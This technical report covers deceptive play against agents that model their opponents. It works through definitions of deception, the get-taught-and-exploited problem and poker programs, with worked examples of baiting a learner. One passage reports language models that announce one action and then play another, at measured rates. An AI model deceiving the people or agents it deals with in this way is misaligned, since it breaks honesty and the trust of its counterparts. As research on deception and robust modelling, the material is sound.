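# Deceptive play against agents that model their opponents, and robust opponent modelling

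## Opponent models, best responses and exploitability

Opponent modelling means predicting how another player will act from its past actions and choosing a response to suit the prediction. In 1951 George Brown described the simplest version, fictitious play, in which each player keeps a tally of the other's past moves and uses it as a forecast. Chess programmers came to the idea separately. Their programs planned against a flawless opponent, but a program that knew a real player's habits and blind spots could get better results. Work on poker, negotiation software and robot football followed. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model broadly as a function that takes some part of the record of play and returns a prediction, which may concern the next move, a style of play (such as "defensive") or a goal.

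A player who knows that an opponent is keeping such a record can choose actions for their effect on it. In this report, the modeller is the player who builds the model and responds to it, and the deceiver is the player who picks actions partly to make that model false.

### One game, played many times

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously show heads or tails. Here the modeller wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are reversed. A table of payoffs for every pair of actions is a normal-form game, and playing the same game round after round makes it a repeated game. In standard terms, a pure strategy always picks the same action and a mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*).

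Matching pennies is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, independently in each round. A modeller who always shows heads wins 70% of rounds and loses 30%, earning an average of 0.4 a round. This is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this particular opponent. If the modeller shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the modeller earns an average of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) a round. When q is 0.7, the second factor is 0.4, so the modeller earns the most by setting p to 1. Copying the opponent's 70% earns only 0.16.

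Set p to one half instead and the first factor is zero, so the opponent's habits stop mattering. This is the equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and in a two-player zero-sum game such a strategy also carries a guarantee: no opponent can push its expected payoff below a certain figure, the game value. In matching pennies the game value is 0. Unfortunately the coin-flipper also earns 0 against somebody who shows heads every single time. (Matching pennies is extreme in this respect. A poker player at equilibrium still profits from an opponent's outright blunders.)

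Leaving equilibrium makes a strategy exploitable. Its exploitability is how far below the game value an opponent can hold its expected payoff by best-responding.

| Modeller's strategy | Payoff against 70% heads | Payoff against a best-responding opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 70% of the time | 0.16 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always heads | 0.4 | −1 | 1 |

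The row for always showing heads has the highest expected profit but also the greatest risk, since an opponent who notices can switch to tails and win every round. In this game, every 0.1 of expected profit exposes the modeller to a possible loss of 0.25. The trade-off is much worse against an opponent who shows heads only 55% of the time, because always showing heads then risks a loss of 1 for an expected profit of 0.1.

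The opponent's 70% strategy is also exploitable, by 0.4. In a zero-sum game, this is the most the modeller can gain over the game value. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this gain as what an equilibrium player gives up against a fixed opponent who is not at equilibrium.

### Announcing a strategy first

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by announcing a fixed mixed strategy to which the other player then best-responds. In matching pennies, announcing anything except equal chances lets the opponent win on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0, the same as the game value. The two values are equal in every constant-sum game by the minimax theorem, as *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) notes.

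In mixed-motive games, a player can earn far more by announcing its strategy in advance than it earns in equilibrium. One example is an asymmetric version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied with human subjects, and that Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave to language models. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Row earns 1 for a mismatch, 2 for matching on Bottom and Right, and 8 for matching on Top and Left. In equilibrium, Column plays Left only one time in eight, and Row earns 1.875 a round. If Row instead announces that it will play Top just under half the time, Left becomes Column's best response by a small margin, and Row earns nearly 4.5. Column earns about 1.5 in both cases.

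Row more than doubles its payoff here without misleading anyone. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the profit from deception against the Stackelberg value rather than the game value, because a payoff that a player could have earned openly should not be credited to deception.

Regret measures a learner's performance in a repeated game as the payoff it missed compared with the best single action in hindsight. If the opponent showed 70 heads in 100 rounds, always matching heads would have earned 40, so a learner that earned 25 has a regret of 15. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match goes on, whatever the opponent does. A player facing such a learner does not need to announce the Stackelberg strategy. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), simply repeating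 it will, under mild conditions, earn close to the Stackelberg value per round.

### What goes into an opponent model

The oldest kind of model is a table of action frequencies. After 100 rounds with 70 heads, the modeller puts the chance of heads at 0.7 and best-responds. In matching pennies, it only needs to know whether that chance is above or below one half, and an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time will show a majority of heads after ten rounds with probability 0.85. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) confirms that such counting is enough to exploit a static opponent in any two-player normal-form game. Poker is harder because a player who folds does not reveal the cards, so the modeller often cannot tell which situation an action belongs to. More elaborate versions keep separate counts for different circumstances, such as rounds just after the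 opponent has lost. All of these models start by assuming that the opponent draws actions from fixed probabilities. Some relax this assumption by giving recent moves more weight, which lets the estimate follow a slow drift but makes it noisier.

A second approach starts from a list of types, each a complete description of how some player would behave, and keeps a probability for every type. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the types that gave the latest action a high probability. Suppose the list contains a fair coin-flipper and a player who chooses heads 70% of the time, equally likely at the start. Seven heads in ten rounds move the odds to about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the 70% heads player, and 70 in 100 move them to roughly 3,700 to 1. Albrecht and Stone count this speed as the method's attraction when the true type, or something close to it, is on the list. A type may itself be a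 learner, so the method can handle an opponent that changes in one of the listed ways, but most versions assume that the opponent keeps the same type throughout play. The weakness is that the probabilities always add up to one over the list, even if every type on it is wrong. If an opponent strictly alternates heads and tails, the method will become increasingly confident that it faces the fair coin-flipper, although a modeller who had spotted the alternation could win every round.

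In newer systems, a neural network learns its own description of the opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program in which one network condenses each finished hand into a vector and another combines these vectors into a summary of the session. The program bases its play on this summary. In Leduc Hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards and two betting rounds, it won 1.10 betting units a hand from a pool of weak opponents, while an equilibrium strategy won 0.41 from the same pool. When the past hands were hidden from the trained program, its winnings dropped to 0.54, so about half of its profit came from using them. The assumptions built into such a system about how opponents change depend on its training. This program trained against weak players that never adapt and against frozen earlier copies of itself, which react to past hands. Its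 test opponents follow fixed probability tables, except for one in an even smaller poker game, which switches between two tables every 50 hands regardless of what the program does.

### Why model anyone, if equilibrium play is safe

Modelling opponents is useful because they often stray from equilibrium, and equilibrium play gains only part of what their mistakes are worth. In a recent experiment by Foster, six language models played the lopsided matching pennies game at several prize levels, in thousands of separate one-shot decisions. Foster used half of each model's replies to a given prompt to choose the best single counter-action, then scored that action on the other half. The counter-player earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. Some of the predictable play came from a model that could work out the equilibrium. In all 16 of the replies by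 Google's Gemma 4 that Foster sampled and read, the model calculated the equilibrium mixture but then reasoned its way to one definite action.

Access to a random-number tool cut the profit to between 4% and 14% for four of the models, and to a statistically undetectable level for the other two. *GENSTRAT* (2026) likewise reports that no language model it tested randomizes as the equilibrium does, but good players stand to lose little from this. At the decisions where the equilibrium randomizes, a best-responding opponent could take about 0.02 chips a deal from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 from the weakest group. Modelling an opponent is worth less the closer that opponent plays to equilibrium.

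In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) show how this affects a modeller's results. They trained a program first to predict its opponent's actions in Leduc Hold'em and then to exploit them. For the test, they built twelve opponents by altering an equilibrium strategy, for example to call or raise too often. They dealt the program and an equilibrium player identical cards. Payoffs are in big blinds, poker's standard betting unit.

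| Exploitability of the opponents | Number of opponents | Gain over equilibrium play, per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 3 | −0.171 to −0.020 |
| 0.33 to 0.34 | 3 | −0.021 to +0.139 |
| 0.46 to 0.60 | 5 | +0.013 to +0.193 |
| 1.26 | 1 | +0.821 |

The average gain is 0.106 a hand, but nearly two thirds of the total comes from the wildest opponent, a compulsive raiser. Without that opponent, the average falls to about 0.04. Against an equilibrium player, the program did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play would have. Its worst result, −0.171, came against a player who calls a little too often, and Caen and colleagues suspect that the program kept bluffing someone who rarely folds. If so, the problem was how the program responded to its predictions, and a more accurate model would not have fixed it. On this evidence, modelling helps when the opponent is far from equilibrium and can lose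 money when the opponent is close to it, and a modeller does not know at the start which kind of opponent it faces.

The benefit of modelling an opponent also depends on the opponent's goal. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents race for food on a grid where each could see only its surroundings, and gave one of them a model that predicts where its rival is heading. On the map with scattered food, in the configurations where training was stable, the model gained the agent 0.31 to 0.64 extra items a game against rivals that only sought food. Against a rival that could see the whole board and shadowed the learner to deny it food, the advantage was at most 0.12, well within the noise of three training runs. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the rival's target being the learner itself, which left little for the model to infer.

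The shadowing rival reacted to the learner but did not try to mislead it. The 70% heads player from earlier, however, could be using heads as bait. Over 100 rounds, a modeller that always shows heads wins about 40 more rounds than it loses. The opponent then switches to showing only tails. Because the tally stands at 70 heads to 30 tails, a modeller that relies on its counts keeps showing heads for another 40 rounds and loses them all, which erases its earlier gain.

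At constant stakes, this crude version of the trick only breaks even. The pool shark, an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, does better by playing badly until the other person agrees to play for money. Other deceivers may find sequences of moves that work without raising the stakes. How much can a modeller lose to an opponent that chose its behaviour for the modeller to observe? How much of the profit from modelling can the modeller keep while guarding against that loss?

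## What counts as deceptive play

Suppose the pool shark can beat an opponent four times in five, but deliberately loses enough of the free games to make the opponent believe the shark wins only one game in five. When they play for $100, the opponent expects to win $60 on average but will actually lose an average of $60.

Almost everyone would call that deception. Bluffing in poker is a harder case, and so is mostly showing heads for an hour and then switching to tails out of boredom. Researchers have defined deceptive play in several ways, and such cases count as deception under some definitions but not others.

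### Three definitions

Ahmadi and colleagues define the honest side first. Play is non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows. The most a player can earn this way is the Stackelberg value, and the deception bonus is whatever the best sequence of actions earns on top of that. Over T rounds,

deception bonus = max Σ u(a_t, b_t) − T × V

Here a_t is the deceiver's action in round t, b_t is the learner's response to the actions before round t, u is the deceiver's payoff and V is the Stackelberg value per round. The maximum is over all sequences of actions. A shark who announces their true skill gets no bet and earns nothing, so all of the shark's winnings count as bonus.

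Because the formula takes the best possible sequence, the bonus describes a game and a learner, not an individual player. The definition of non-deceptive play does classify players, but by whether their strategy is fixed, which is not quite the same as whether it is honest. For example, a player who truthfully announces fifty rounds of heads followed by fifty of tails is not following a fixed mixed strategy, yet the announcement would not fool anyone who listened. The count-based learners that Ahmadi and colleagues study choose their next move based only on how often the opponent has played each action, so they do just as badly with the announcement as without it.

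A second definition starts from the victim's beliefs. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, consider a victim that keeps a probability for each type of opponent, and a deceiver that can simulate how those probabilities will move. In one of their examples, buyers feign interest in an item they do not want, so that the seller misjudges their preferences and offers the item they do want at a lower price. A deceptive policy "knowingly installs false belief" and meets three conditions:

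- **Gain:** the policy earns the deceiver at least as much, in expectation, as any other policy.
- **False belief:** for some set of rounds, the victim considers another type at least as probable as the deceiver's true type.
- **Cost:** the victim acts on the false belief and receives less than it expected.

Taken literally, the gain condition excludes clumsy deception from deceptive play. The player who shows 70 heads in 100 rounds and then switches to tails only breaks even against a modeller that follows its tally. Alternating tails and heads would have won every round (if the modeller shows heads when the tally is level), so baiting the modeller was not the best policy available.

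The false-belief condition, by contrast, is very easy to meet. If the opponent's true type is missing from the victim's list of possible types, the victim gives it a probability of zero, and the condition holds from the first round whatever the opponent does. This is true of the deceivers that Alon and colleagues simulate, because they reason one level deeper than the victim, and the victim can only represent opponents that reason less deeply than it does. Whether play counts as deceptive therefore depends mostly on the word "knowingly" and on the cost condition.

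Ideally, Alon and colleagues would measure the harm from deception by comparing the victim's payoff with that of a player who saw through the trick. The victim never observes that second payoff, so they instead measure how far the victim's payoff falls short of what the victim expected. In the pool game, someone who saw through the shark would decline the bet and earn nothing, so the deception costs the victim $60. The shortfall from expectation is $120, which overstates the damage. Either figure would expose the shark over enough games.

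*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) treats deception as a planning problem in which only the agent acts, while an adversary watches and updates its belief by a fixed rule. The agent receives a "belief-induced reward", which depends on its position, its action, the time and the adversary's current belief. In the running example, robbers head for one of several banks. Reaching their target bank earns a positive reward if the police expect them at another bank and a negative reward if the police have guessed correctly. Everything else gives zero reward. Robbers who know how the police draw conclusions from a route can plan over combinations of position and belief. Often the best route heads for the wrong bank first and turns late, leaving the police little time to change their minds.

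Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of knowledge about the adversary's belief, or about how that belief affects the reward, to plan better. The belief need not be false, so a strong player who shows off to make a rival give up would count as a deceiver, even though the rival has learned something true. The definition is more useful as an account of what a deceiver needs to know: what the adversary believes now, how it updates that belief, and what it does as a result.

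### Why an equilibrium bluff is different

Poker players bluff at equilibrium too, and Kuhn poker is a simple example. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card, and either may then bet one more chip. If the first player checks (declines to bet), the second player at equilibrium always bets with a king and bets one time in three with a jack. Betting with the jack is a bluff because the jack cannot win a showdown.

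A first player who holds the queen and sees this bet can work out that the bettor has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips if the bet was a bluff and loses one if it wasn't, so the expected gain is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. Calling and folding are therefore equally good, and the second player would lose nothing by announcing the bluffing rate before the match.

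Ahmadi and colleagues note that earlier work often modelled deception as this kind of randomisation. They treat such randomisation as mere unpredictability, and under their definition an equilibrium strategy is never deceptive.

The definition by Alon and colleagues gives the same answer. In one of their test games, a player has private information about which of two payoff tables applies. A hidden card works in much the same way, so it can stand in for the player's type. A bluff with the jack then meets the false-belief condition, since the opponent thinks the king is three times as likely as the jack. It also meets the gain condition, because betting the jack earns exactly as much as checking it. But it fails the cost condition, because over many deals the opponent who holds the queen gets what it expected on average, whether it calls or folds. A player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate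 for an evening and then stops bluffing does impose a cost, because opponents who have started to call more often will then lose more bets to kings.

Some researchers also call equilibrium play deceptive. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender with private information randomises so that an attacker ends up with a belief of 0.53 against 0.47, where both targets look equally attractive. The paper calls this "purposeful deception" because shaping the attacker's belief improves the defender's expected result. It contrasts this with misleading behaviour that a designer adds for its own sake, which can make performance worse. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. At equilibrium, the attacker already allows for the defender's strategy and draws correct conclusions from what it sees, lacking only the private information. A modeller that has been fooled is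 wrong about the strategy itself and would act differently if it learned the true one.

Concealment is closer to bluffing than to baiting. In hidden-role games, players belong to secret teams and choose how much to reveal. A player who reveals little leaves others uncertain but does not necessarily mislead them. The distinction is not sharp, though. In a second example from Ornik and Topcu, an agent uses camouflage as it moves towards a goal that the adversary already knows, and they call that deception as well.

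Opponent shaping, in which one agent deliberately interferes with how another learns, is a separate case. If the learner adjusts its strategy in small steps towards whatever would have raised its payoff, the shaping agent alters those steps. Alon and colleagues describe this as direct manipulation, whereas their own deceivers work indirectly by changing what the victim perceives. The two overlap because every move against a count-based learner is both evidence and an input to the update. But shaping need not leave anybody with a false belief. An agent can steer a learning partner towards mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the partner may end up with a perfectly accurate model.

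### Boredom and accidental patterns

Two harder cases involve no plan to mislead. In one, a player who has been showing 70% heads gets bored and switches to 70% tails. In the other, a simple learning program drifts into long runs of heads followed by long runs of tails. The program repeats whatever has worked recently and does not represent its opponent's beliefs.

| Case | Ahmadi and colleagues | Alon and colleagues | Ornik and Topcu |
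|---|---|---|---|
| Pool shark | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Equilibrium bluffer | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Bored player | Fails the test for non-deceptive play | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Drifting learner | Fails the test for non-deceptive play | Not deceptive as worded, but can meet all three conditions | Depends on whether training counts as knowledge |

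The bored player's strategy is not fixed, so it does not meet Ahmadi and colleagues' definition of non-deceptive. Calling it deceptive would still be odd, since their informal description of deception includes deliberately behaving one way to shape expectations. Their mathematics has no term for deliberateness and does not need one, because it measures how much the best sequence could earn.

The drifting learner exposes a similar gap in the definition by Alon and colleagues, whose equations leave out the word "knowingly". If the program has settled on the most profitable policy available, while its opponent mistakes its type and earns less than expected, all three conditions hold even though no one has knowingly deceived anyone.

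*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes one way to fill the gap, a behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway. The shark would not miss shots on purpose if the opponent were certain to be overconfident anyway, so the shark intends the false belief. The bored player would still have switched, so that player does not intend it.

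For the learner, the answer depends on how the pattern arose. Suppose the runs of heads survived in training because opponents mispredicted what came next. If opponents had been guaranteed to mispredict anyway, there would have been no reason for the runs, so the false belief counts as intended even though the program doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. If the runs came from random exploration, the false belief doesn't count as intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* itself applies the test to the design of an algorithm, which would shift the question to what the program's builders were trying to achieve.

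*AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour, whether or not the sender intends this. This definition is practical because an outsider can test for deception by watching what happens. It would cover the learner whose pattern keeps recurring and benefiting it, but not the player who got bored once.

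With language models, researchers can look for intention more directly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) counts a model as deceptive when it announces one action and plays another, and separately checks the private plan the model wrote beforehand. Across three models and six games, the rate depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 96.7% of trials in one game and 15.3% in another, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 61.9% to none in 1,000 trials. When a model broke an announcement, its private plan had usually described the deviation. A definition based on announcements is easy to apply, but it misses a pool shark who never mentions their ability, and it includes broken promises that no one believed.

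### What intention changes for the victim

An opponent's intention doesn't change how much the modeller loses to a given sequence of actions. A count-based learner responds only to how often the opponent has played each action. If the opponent plays 70 heads in 100 rounds and then switches to only tails, the modeller loses 40, whether the opponent played the earlier heads to mislead it or out of habit.

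Even the bored player's milder change makes the modeller lose about as much. When the player shows tails 70% of the time, the lead of 40 heads in the tally shrinks by an average of 0.4 a round. The modeller therefore keeps showing heads for about 100 more rounds and loses an average of 0.4 in each, or about 40 in total.

Afterwards, the bored player carries on showing mostly tails, so the tally catches up and the modeller goes back to earning 0.4 a round. A deceiver waits for the modeller to change its response and then switches again. Knowing the opponent's intention would therefore help the modeller predict the next sequence, even though the intention doesn't affect how much the modeller lost in the last one.

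It also affects which remedy makes sense. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness from safety, and argues that most earlier methods achieve only one. Robustness means still profiting when the model is inaccurate because data are scarce or the opponent varies, while safety means protecting the payoff against a deceptive opponent. For instance, giving recent rounds more weight lets a modeller recover faster from the bored player, but it may well backfire against a deceiver, who then needs fewer rounds of bait to mislead the modeller.

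### Get taught and exploited

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, describe an opponent that plays one strategy for several rounds to trick the modeller and then exploits the response. They call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem and credit it to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007), an essay on which research agendas for learning agents are sensible. For a two-player zero-sum game, the argument can be laid out like this:

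1. The modeller's strategy in each round depends on what the opponent has done so far.
2. The opponent chooses those actions and can work out, at least roughly, how the modeller will respond.
3. Some records of play lead the modeller to a strategy with positive exploitability.
4. Nothing obliges the opponent to go on behaving as it did, so it can best-respond to the modeller's current strategy whenever it likes.
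5. Therefore, the opponent can lead the modeller to an exploitable strategy and then hold its expected payoff below the game value until the model catches up.

Premise 3 is hard to give up. A modeller that never reached an exploitable strategy, whatever it observed, could choose only among equilibrium strategies, and matching pennies has only one. Premise 2 is the most open to doubt, because an opponent may not know how the modeller learns. But a deceiver does not need to know this completely. The pool shark needs to know only that people bet when they think they will win.

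The conclusion applies to a stretch of the match, not the final score. For the modeller to lose overall, the opponent must also win more after the switch than it gave away while teaching. The crude bait in matching pennies narrowly fails this requirement. The shark meets it by teaching in free games and winning in paid ones. A poker player could do something similar within the ordinary rules by making mistakes in small pots and exploiting the response in large ones.

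A modeller that gambles only with its winnings can still lose in expectation. Suppose it is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds, in a game whose value is zero, and then limits its exploitability to $1 a round, so that it expects to lose at most the $50 it has won. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that the $50 may have been luck against an opponent who was playing equilibrium all along, in which case deviating can make the modeller's expected total negative. They concluded in 2011 that no one could exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the game value. Ge and colleagues recount that Ganzfried and Sandholm overturned this conclusion in 2015 by showing that safe methods exist, provided the modeller risks only what it has won in expectation, excluding gains from luck.

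## Poker programs that model their opponents

For years, two-player limit Texas hold'em was the main test of opponent modelling. Each player gets two private cards, then five public cards are dealt in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player may fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise by a fixed amount. If neither player folds, both show their cards and the better hand wins. Researchers often count winnings in small bets, the size of a bet in the first two rounds and half the size of a bet in the last two.

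Modelling an opponent can greatly increase a poker program's winnings. *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2006) describes Vexbot, an adaptive program from the University of Alberta. Against a program that raises at every opportunity, Vexbot won 2.98 small bets a hand, while PsOpti, a program from the same group that approximates equilibrium play, won 1.35.

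### What a poker program gets to see

A program can also easily form a wrong model of its opponent. Because folded cards stay hidden, it cannot tell whether the opponent sensibly folded a weak hand or mistakenly folded the best one. Matches against people are short, and Billings and colleagues wanted a program to learn within 100 hands. Strong players also change their style during a session.

Luck obscures most of what a program could learn from its results. Over 40,000 hands, the result of a match between two programs had a standard deviation of about 0.03 small bets a hand. Over 200 hands, the standard deviation is about 0.4 small bets a hand, eight times the margin by which Vexbot beat PsOpti. A program with a slightly wrong model could lose for tens of thousands of hands before its losses stood out from bad luck.

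The opponent also partly controls which hands the modeller sees. They can keep betting until somebody calls to advertise a bluff, or fold to a raise to hide one.

For each sequence of bets, Vexbot records how often the opponent folded, called or raised, and how strong the opponent's hand was whenever the sequence ended in a showdown. It then searches the ways the current hand could continue and picks the action with the highest expected value.

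In an example from Billings and colleagues, the program bets in the last round and the opponent raises. The program estimates from past showdowns that 20% of such raises are bluffs. It has already put in 4 small bets, which it loses if it folds. Calling brings its total to 6 and the pot to 12, so calling with a hand that beats only a bluff has an expected value of 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6 small bets. This is slightly better than folding, and remains so as long as more than one raise in six is a bluff. The decision therefore depends on a bluffing rate that the program learned from the hands it happened to see.

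### Weighing whole strategies

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) replaced these tallies with Bayesian updating over a list of types, each a complete poker strategy. After every hand, the program multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that the strategy would produce the observed actions. After a showdown, it knows the opponent's cards and can calculate this probability directly. After a fold, it has to add up the probabilities over all the cards the opponent could have held.

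Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section, shows how much information a modeller can lose when a folded card stays hidden. Suppose the modeller bets with the king and the opponent folds, holding either the queen or the jack. A timid opponent would fold both cards. A stubborn one would fold the jack but call half the time with the queen, so it would fold with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. The fold therefore multiplies the odds that the opponent is timid by only 4/3. If the modeller could see that the folded card was a queen, those odds would double.

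Hold'em has too many possible opponent strategies to weigh them all, so Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 at random before each match and updated only the weights of those. They tried playing a best response to the whole weighted set, to the most probable strategy, and to one picked at random according to the weights.

In Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues played 1,000 matches of 200 hands against each kind of opponent. All three versions won more than Vexbot did from opponents drawn from the same distribution as the 1,000 candidates, which they call the best possible scenario for their approach. In full Texas hold'em, they tested only the random-pick version, which did about as well as Vexbot. They published the winnings as graphs, without exact totals. They also played Leduc matches against Vexbot itself but drew no conclusions, because Vexbot adapts and their method assumes a fixed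 strategy. They deliberately put off the problem of modelling and deceiving opponents that learn.

Even a fixed opponent can defeat this method, as *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* proves with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the program has three candidate strategies:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
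| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An equal blend of the three would be exactly right, but Bayes' rule puts more and more weight on A, the single candidate that fits best. After 300 rounds in which each move comes up 100 times, A leads C by more than 600 to 1. The program then always plays scissors, the best response to A. This does no harm against the actual opponent, but anyone who noticed could win every round by playing rock.

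The inaccuracy reduced winnings only slightly when the same work tested the methods in Kuhn poker against 100 random fixed opponents, for 3,000 hands each and with only ten candidates. By the end, best-responding to the weighted set earned 0.557 chips a hand, compared with 0.576 for a perfect best response. A new method that searches all strategies for the most probable one earned 0.573. This method converges on the opponent's true strategy only if the program keeps making plays that reveal enough about the opponent, and best-responding to the current model does not guarantee that.

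### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm built a program called Deviation-Based Best Response, which needs no list of candidate strategies. It assumes that the opponent plays an approximate equilibrium until the evidence suggests otherwise. For each decision in the betting, it estimates the probability of an action as

(5 × equilibrium probability + times the opponent chose the action) ÷ (5 + times the opponent faced the decision)

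If the equilibrium raises half the time and the opponent has raised in three of ten chances, the estimate is (2.5 + 3) ÷ 15, or 37%. After 300 raises in 1,000 chances, it is 30%.

The program tracks how often an opponent raises, but not with which cards. It assumes that an opponent who raises less often than the equilibrium strategy has dropped the weakest hands from the equilibrium raises and kept the strongest. It ignores any cards the opponent shows.

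In each match of 3,000 hands, the program played its approximate equilibrium for the first 1,000 and then recalculated its model and best response every 50 hands. Four of the opponents followed trivial rules. The other three were competition entrants that Ganzfried and Sandholm picked for having performed worst.

| Opponent | Approximate equilibrium, small bets a hand | Modelling program, small bets a hand |
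|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Always calls | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The gains are large, but the program's model still led it into mistakes for a while, even though none of these opponents tried to mislead it. Against the player that always raises, its win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began to exploit that player. In one of those hands, it had a very weak hand and raised on the last card. It had rarely seen how this opponent responds to a raise there, so its model defaulted to the equilibrium strategy. That strategy would have folded weak hands, but the opponent raised again, as it always does.

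Ganzfried and Sandholm accept that a strong opponent might exploit the program significantly. They suggest that the program try to exploit its opponent only while its win rate is above some threshold. A deceptive opponent could keep the win rate above that threshold by losing on purpose at first.

### Choosing among prepared responses

*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that estimates during play how much each of several prepared strategies would win, rather than estimating the opponent's strategy.

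They started with records of 13 programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. From these records they computed a restricted response to each program, a strategy that exploits the program's habits while limiting its own losses against a best-responding opponent to about 0.1 small bets a hand. They then chose four responses that together did well against imitations of the whole field.

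During a match, the program mixes the responses with weights

w_i = exp(0.025 × G_i) ÷ Σ exp(0.025 × G_j)

where G_i is the estimated total that response i would have won so far. No weight may fall below 2%. The program updates every G after every hand, including those of responses it hardly used, by working out what each would have won. It also considers other private cards it might have held, which removes some of the luck.

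Bard and colleagues entered this program into a rerun of the 2011 competition. It had no responses tailored to that year's entrants. It won 0.317 small bets a hand on average, while the original winner had won 0.276. A version with a larger portfolio won 0.290, probably because it spent longer trying out responses that added little.

They criticise earlier portfolio programs for using a learning rule whose guarantee assumes that no adversary manipulates the payoffs. Theirs keeps regret low even against an adversary, although the competition did not test it against a planned deception. The limit on each response helps too. A deceiver can influence which mixture the program plays, but every mixture loses at most about 0.1 small bets a hand. (Bard and colleagues calculated that limit in a simplified version of hold'em, so it could be higher in the full game.)

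### What a few failed bluffs buy

A small example shows what it would cost a deceptive player to bait a program that, like Vexbot, learns from showdowns. In the last round, the pot holds 4 chips and the deceiver can bet 2. The program always has a middling hand that beats any bluff and loses to any strong hand. Calling risks 2 chips to win 6, so the program at least breaks even on average if a quarter or more of the deceiver's bets are bluffs. It starts with a default record of eight bets, two of them bluffs, and calls whenever bluffs make up at least a quarter of the record.

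1. The deceiver bets four hopeless hands and the program calls each time. The deceiver loses 8 chips that it could have saved by checking.
2. The record now contains 6 bluffs in 12 bets, so the program believes that half of the deceiver's bets are bluffs.
3. The deceiver now bets only strong hands. The program calls 12 of these bets before its record falls back to a quarter, at 6 bluffs in 24. Each call earns the deceiver 2 chips more than a fold would have, or 24 in total.

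The deceiver's apparent gain of 16 chips is no more than it would have made through equilibrium play. An equilibrium opponent would call two thirds of all bets in this spot, so without any bait it would have called about 8 of the 12 strong bets and paid the same 16 chips. The crude bait in matching pennies also gained nothing over equilibrium play.

Raising the stakes after the bait changes this. Suppose the program keeps one record for all half-pot bets, and the 12 strong hands occur in pots of 40 chips, where the bet is 20.

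| | Cost of bait | Earned from later calls | Net | Same strong hands against equilibrium | Gain from baiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pots throughout | 8 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Later pots ten times larger | 8 | 240 | 232 | 160 | 72 |

Real programs combine records in this way because most exact betting sequences come up too rarely to learn from separately. Limit poker leaves less room for the trick because the last bet is the same size in every pot. The deceiver also has to wait for strong hands, and getting 12 of them in large pots could take hundreds of hands.

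The opposite bait costs the deceiver less. If the deceiver first bets with a strong hand and the program calls, the record becomes 2 bluffs in 9 bets, which is below a quarter. The program then folds to every bet, so it sees no more of the deceiver's cards and its record never changes. The deceiver can win 4 chips with every hopeless hand for the rest of the match. A program that wrongly expected bluffs would instead discover its mistake, because it would call and see the cards.

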